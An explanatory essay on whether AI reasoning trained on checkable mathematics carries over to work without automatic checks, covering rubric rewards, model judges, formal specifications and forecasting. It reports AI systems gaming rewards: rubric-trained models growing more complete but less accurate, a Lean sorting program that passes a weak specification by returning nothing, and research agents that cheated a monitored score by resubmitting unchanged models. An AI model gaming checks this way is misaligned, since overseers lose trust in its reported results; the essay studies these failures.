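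Pass@k can mislead because it usually counts any correct final answer, even a lucky one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would solve about 23% of the problems if it had 256 attempts at each. Some of the original models' successes at large k may be lucky guesses, which would make reinforcement learning look less useful than it is.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that when a trained model picks a different token from the original model, that token was usually already among the original's leading candidates. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what the model wrote without reshaping how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

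Training can make a large practical difference even if it only changes how often a model picks options it already had. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the original model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It will find the solution on average once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate for each choice to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. The original model could have made every one of those choices, but nobody would have run it long enough to see the solution. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts people are willing to allow the original model.

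The distinction matters most when answers can't be checked automatically. A mathematician can run the original model 10,000 times and use Lean to find the one proof that works. Somebody who wants advice on a contract has no such way to find the one good answer in 10,000, so most of a model's usefulness to them comes from greater reliability.

### Uneven results at the frontier

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial systems, so they compare finished ones. Epoch AI ranks GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics and overall, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Claude models have had the opposite profile for several generations. In May, Epoch found that they did better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their overall scores would predict, though the shortfall in mathematics was shrinking.

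Six months later, Claude helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis. A system's average score on benchmark problems is evidently a poor guide to what it can achieve on one problem with an expert's help and a great deal of computing.

The coding ranking also depends on who does the testing. OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranks Astra first on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands.

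Artificial Analysis also tests models on simulated office projects that would take people weeks and involve thousands of files. Astra scored about 90 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale for such ratings means it would win about 63% of direct comparisons between the two. Its analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse. This is some evidence of progress on work that is hard to check, but it does not show that mathematical training caused the progress.

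Research is a harder test because part of the job is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' results and rejected both.

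The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online. The authors also understood the questions unusually well, but they may have favoured their own approach. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate.

OpenAI gives a more favourable account of its own agents. On 6 September 2026, it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

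OpenAI relied on its own measurements for this claim. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people still decide what needs to be done, and several agents take on limited pieces of it. eWeek adds that the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

### Why these comparisons do not measure transfer

These comparisons cannot establish that mathematical skill fails to carry over to work that cannot be checked, because too many things differ between them.

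AI companies keep their training mixtures secret, but they almost certainly train on code as well as mathematics. Astra's programming score may therefore owe a lot to programming exercises and little to mathematics. A lower score may only mean that OpenAI trained less on those exercises.

Tasks also differ in length. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each hour of making a mistake it never recovers from. It will get through a four-hour task 96% of the time, but a six-day (144-hour) project only about 24% of the time. So an agent could succeed at short problems and fail at research even if it were equally good at both kinds of thinking.

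Scoring is uncertain too. Two experts may disagree about whether a research paper makes progress, whereas checking a proof in Lean gives the same result each time. A low score from an expert can be due to a weak result, a strict judge or a poorly worded question.

A company could get a clearer answer by training two copies of a large model, one with mathematical problems and one without, and giving both the same long projects. Experts could then grade the results without knowing which copy produced them. The experiment would measure transfer for only one model and one training recipe, but it would separate the effect of mathematics from that of the rest of the training.

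### What people concluded from the Riemann proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, sees the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as the warning sign that people had named in advance. thezvi quotes him as writing that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Most of the effort in making weapons-grade uranium goes into reaching about that level.

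His claim is only that developers can reuse the methods in any field that has a check, which is close to Jason Wei's rule that AI will master whatever is easy to verify. Cheng and colleagues' experiment supports this narrower claim. Training on mathematics did little for logic puzzles, but training on logic puzzles worked well. METR's survey is less favourable, because it found no clear acceleration on seven problems with a precise numerical score.

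The weakest part of the argument is the claim that "make AI better at making AI" belongs on the list. A program can measure whether new code makes a model run faster, but not whether a research question is worth six days' work, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed all the engineering but struggled with the open questions. The uranium comparison holds only if little work remains, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky could still be right about the danger, since an AI system that did only the measurable part of AI research might speed up the research as a whole considerably.

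Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes much further. He argues in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that AI has now exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. Other fields needed specific knowledge, context and know-how, he says, but "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". But if a lack of context and know-how held AI back in medicine or law, proving a theorem does not supply them. Wang also treats difficulty as a single scale, so that a system at the top can do everything below. Astra's and Claude's different profiles are hard to fit on such a scale.

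Timothy B. Lee, writing in Understanding AI, raises the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Lee says nobody knows which of the two possibilities is right.

The evidence supports a weaker version of his suggestion. Huan and colleagues' model improved at science questions and at understanding conversations after training on mathematics alone, so the benefit can extend beyond mathematics and code. But the gains outside those fields were smaller and less dependable, and *Breaking Barriers* found none. Wedding planning also involves difficulties unrelated to reasoning. The prompt doesn't include the couple's tastes or the family quarrels, and nobody learns whether the seating plan worked until the wedding.

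Sébastien Bubeck and Ernest Ryu of OpenAI made the best-developed case for transfer in April, before the proof, on OpenAI Podcast's *What happens now that AI is good at math?* (2026). The Decoder summarises it in *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*. Bubeck and Ryu argue that a single mistake ruins a long proof, so a system that can produce long proofs must be able to find and correct its own errors, an ability that biology and materials science also need. Bubeck adds that OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics, and that students learn mathematics because it teaches them to think logically, even if they never write proofs.

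If each step of an argument is right 99.9% of the time, a 1,000-step argument will be free of mistakes only about 37% of the time unless something corrects them. A mathematician can find a faulty step by rereading the proof. In biology, a logical plan may fail because a protein clumps together, which rereading the plan would not reveal. Mathematical training may well help a model catch errors of logic in any field but do little about errors of fact.

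The controlled experiments only partly support the pair. Reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with other subjects in Huan and colleagues' tests, but training small models on chat prompts improved their mathematics almost as much as training them on mathematics did, so mathematics may not be special. Ryu solved a 42-year-old problem in optimisation in 12 hours with ChatGPT, after working on it for more than 40 hours without the model, but he had to catch its errors and steer it towards promising ideas.

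Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician and one of the sceptics, argued on an Epoch podcast in January 2026 that AI could remain strong in some parts of mathematics and weak in others for a long time. If ability is uneven even within mathematics, there is less reason to expect it to carry over evenly to other work. Litt has since lost an even-odds bet that nobody would prove the Riemann Hypothesis by the end of 2026, according to thezvi. Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days before the proof appeared. Sceptics have underestimated AI on hard mathematical problems, but this does not refute Litt's point, because AI can be extremely good at some kinds of problem and still weak at others.

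After the proof, Tao complained that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. He was mainly criticising how Alpöge and Claude worked, but explaining a proof is also a skill, and Lean cannot check it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

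That failure is striking because the subject was the same and only the automatic check was missing. The proof's length may also have contributed, since even a gifted writer would struggle to explain 17 million lines of code. Within days, though, Anthropic had a far shorter formal proof. A program can check that kind of improvement by counting lines and confirming that the proof is still valid, but judging whether an explanation makes sense requires a reader.

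## Can a task without a checker be given one?

No program can certify that medical advice is good, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer, so developers build substitute checks. These measure something close to what people want, and training favours whatever raises the score, including tricks. Satisfying the check without doing what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses the term more strictly, only for cases where the score rises while results on the real objective get worse.

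### Marking against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, like the mark scheme for an exam. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. In one version, an essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. A second model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the weights.

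Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn. The essential criterion is telling them to cool it under running water, the important one is explaining when to see a doctor, the optional one is mentioning pain relief, and the pitfall is recommending butter. An answer that avoids the pitfall and meets every criterion except explaining when to see a doctor earns (1 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9, or 0.76.

The team trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. A model trained on a judge's plain score from 1 to 10 got 23.9%. Giving the judge a rubric raised the result to 35.9%. Giving it the reference answer without a rubric led to 31.7%, so most of the gain may have come from access to a good answer. Rubric training also improved results on GPQA, the science test, by up to 7% in relative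 terms, and that gain is harder to fake because GPQA has known right answers.

The HealthBench result is less secure because the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared this judge with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones where the panel's majority would not.

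Training made the problem worse. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. It often wrongly credited answers that met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug but leaving out the required dose. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Better judging did not fix the rubrics. The panel compared the original model with the medical model trained using the stronger judge. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when using the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% penalised errors or other unwanted content.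 A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every false claim it might add.

No doctors determined which set of verdicts was right, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each setting. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) did have human experts judge the results. The team extracted rubrics from published papers and used them to train a model to write research plans. The plans grew much longer in early trials, so the team penalised any plan above a length limit. Experts in machine learning preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals. Their preference is better evidence than another model's verdict, though nobody carried out the plans.

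*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues plant known biases in a judge to study when a model begins to exploit them.

### Models as judges

Rubric rewards are only as good as the judge's verdicts. The usual way to compare a judge with experts is Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

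κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.70.

Some automated graders agree with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a κ of 0.86 between its grader and the majority of three physicians, and an average of 0.81 when each physician was compared with the other two. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), models' rankings of medical notes agreed with clinicians' rankings about as well as clinicians' rankings agreed with each other, but neither agreement was strong.

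Other results are less favourable. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that agreement between graders and physicians was about 0.67 on another measure, compared with 0.73 between physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. A developer therefore has to test a judge on the task it will grade.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a κ of only about 0.48. Part of the drop is probably because the 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie. On JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 across judges.

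Features unrelated to quality also sway judges. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. The model Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. It was highly consistent when the team repeated the test, so repetition alone would not have exposed the bias.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the judges preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Three judges also preferred answers that Soumik had padded, whereas Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict on ordinary answers. The padded pairs are a better test for length bias, because a longer ordinary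 answer may really be better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report that stronger judges have smaller biases of this kind but still have them.

### Rewarding the likelihood of a known answer

Some questions have a good written reference answer but no reliable way to grade other answers. A developer can train a model on these questions without a judge by rewarding reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely. After the model writes its reasoning, the training software calculates, token by token, the probability that the model would continue with the reference answer.

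That probability becomes tiny for a long answer. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 50%, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Better reasoning might raise each token's probability to 60% and the whole answer's to about 10⁻²², but both are practically zero as rewards. Their natural logarithms, −69 and −51, are easy to tell apart. *RLPR* (2025) avoids the problem by averaging the token probabilities.

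*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on models with 3 billion parameters. On the MATH benchmark, a Llama model solved 17.1% of problems before training, 42.7% after training with right-or-wrong rewards, and 43.3% with the logarithm. The logarithm did worse when the model sampled tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities instead of always picking the most likely one.

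On long proofs, the logarithmic reward only matched imitation training. The Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, so it had practically stopped reasoning before it answered. The team tried to prevent this but got no better results. The test also measured how well the model predicted the reference proofs, which does not show whether it can write a valid proof itself. The reward depends on the reference proofs too, so reasoning that leads towards a different but equally good proof may earn little.

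### A sorting program that returns nothing

Programmers can turn some tasks into theorems by writing a specification of what a program must do. A proof assistant then checks a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. The weak point is the specification, which may not match what the programmer intended, just as a formal theorem may differ from the one its author meant.

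Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order. Lean accepts this:

```
def badSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which counts as sorted because it has no two items out of order. If a developer rewarded a model for code verified against this specification, this program would earn as much as a real sort. Requiring the output to be as long as the input rules out this program but allows one that replaces every number with zero. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Then, for the list 3, 1, 3, only 1, 3, 3 passes.

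Even this specification leaves out speed. A program that tries every ordering until it finds the right one satisfies it, but can be too slow to use, because 20 different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

A complete specification can catch errors that years of use have missed. In 2015, researchers trying to prove Java's standard sorting routine correct found that it could crash on certain large inputs. But sorting is unusually easy to specify. If a hospital wanted a booking system that treats patients fairly, its staff would have to agree on what fairness means before anyone could write the specification.

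### Forecasts that time resolves

A forecast can't be checked when it is made, but it can be once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and exaggerating confidence makes the average score worse. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecaster scores 0.21 on average, while one who claims certainty scores 0.30.

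In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI model on its ForecastBench test, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 after adjusting for question difficulty, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. That summer, an AI system from the British company Mantic had finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest. Both results predate the current generation of models.

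Forecasts make a good blind test because nobody can leak an answer that does not exist yet, but they are slow. A question about employment in 2030 cannot supply a training reward before 2030. Developers can use past events instead, but the model may have already read about the outcome.

It also takes many questions to tell skill from luck. Suppose two forecasters' average scores differ by 0.02, and the difference on a single question typically varies by 0.15. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 216 independent questions. But questions may be correlated, for example because many depend on the same election. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two, 216 questions provide only as much information as about 10 independent ones.

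### Automated alignment researchers

Research can have a check if someone chooses a problem with a numerical score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In this study, released by Anthropic in August, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models:

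- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- jailbreaks, or complying with disguised harmful requests
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a supplied source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. Each score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. The team combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, not the 53% an ordinary average would give. The agents never saw the test questions.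 The team also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. In one test, agents given only one benchmark to improve did not find a method that generalised, which suggests that using several benchmarks matters.

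Human researchers did worse than the agents, but the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and revise it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, against an average of 20% for six human proposals, but this compares the agents' best methods with average human ones. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

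A monitor, also running on Claude, found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor might have missed more careful cheating.

Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, and they acknowledge that the agents would have no score to improve if a failure were new or too rare to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably supervise some important tasks in alignment research, so AI systems could produce convincing work with critical errors that nobody notices. Opus 4.8 made no substantial progress on Kirgis and colleagues' open-ended questions. The contrast with Chen and colleagues' results is consistent with the idea that a score helps, but the tasks also differed in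 other ways.

### One claim about the minimum wage

When nobody can check a whole claim, it may still be possible to check parts of it. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. Suppose an AI system claims that this minimum-wage rise reduced employment. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger had surveyed fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and in neighbouring eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum did not change. Average employment per restaurant, with part-time workers counted as half, went from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

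(21.03 − 20.44) − (21.17 − 23.33) = 0.59 + 2.16 = 2.75.

On these figures the rise increased employment by 2.75 workers per restaurant, so the claim looks wrong.

| Part of the argument | Available check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Compare the survey with payroll records | Whether the restaurants represent the wider labour market |
| Code | Run it again on the same data | Whether the method suits the question |
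| Arithmetic | Recalculate | Nothing |
| Citations | Read the sources | Whether the author left out contrary studies |
| Choice of comparison group | See whether the two states moved together before 1992 | Whether they would have continued to do so |
| Relevance elsewhere | Look at other wage rises | Whether a new case is similar enough |

Economists on both sides could say what evidence would count, but they argued for years even over the data. David Neumark and William Wascher later collected payroll records that pointed to a fall in employment, and Card and Krueger answered with government payroll data that showed little effect.

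The comparison group is harder to check, because nobody can observe New Jersey in 1992 without the wage rise. Employment in New Jersey hardly changed, so most of the estimate comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. If New Jersey's restaurants would have added one worker each without the rise, the effect is 0.59 − 1 = −0.41, and the claim that the rise reduced employment is correct. The survey figures and the sums are the same in both cases, so checking them can't settle which case is true.

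*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, takes the optimistic view that splitting quality into criteria makes it practical to verify. Such checks can help a lot. Suppose a study has ten checkable parts, each right 95% of the time, and one judgement that is right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the study is entirely right 42% of the time. Perfect checks on the ten parts raise that to 70%. In bookkeeping, where little depends on judgement, they might remove nearly all the errors.

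But improving those ten checks cannot take the study above 70%, and in the New Jersey case, whether the effect is positive or negative depends on the unchecked judgement. Training on the checkable parts can also make the rest worse, as when Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model became more complete but less accurate. So for claims about causes, the unchecked part usually matters most. Splitting the claim is still worthwhile if the reader gets a separate verdict on each part. A single score of five out of six would hide that the failed part was the comparison group.
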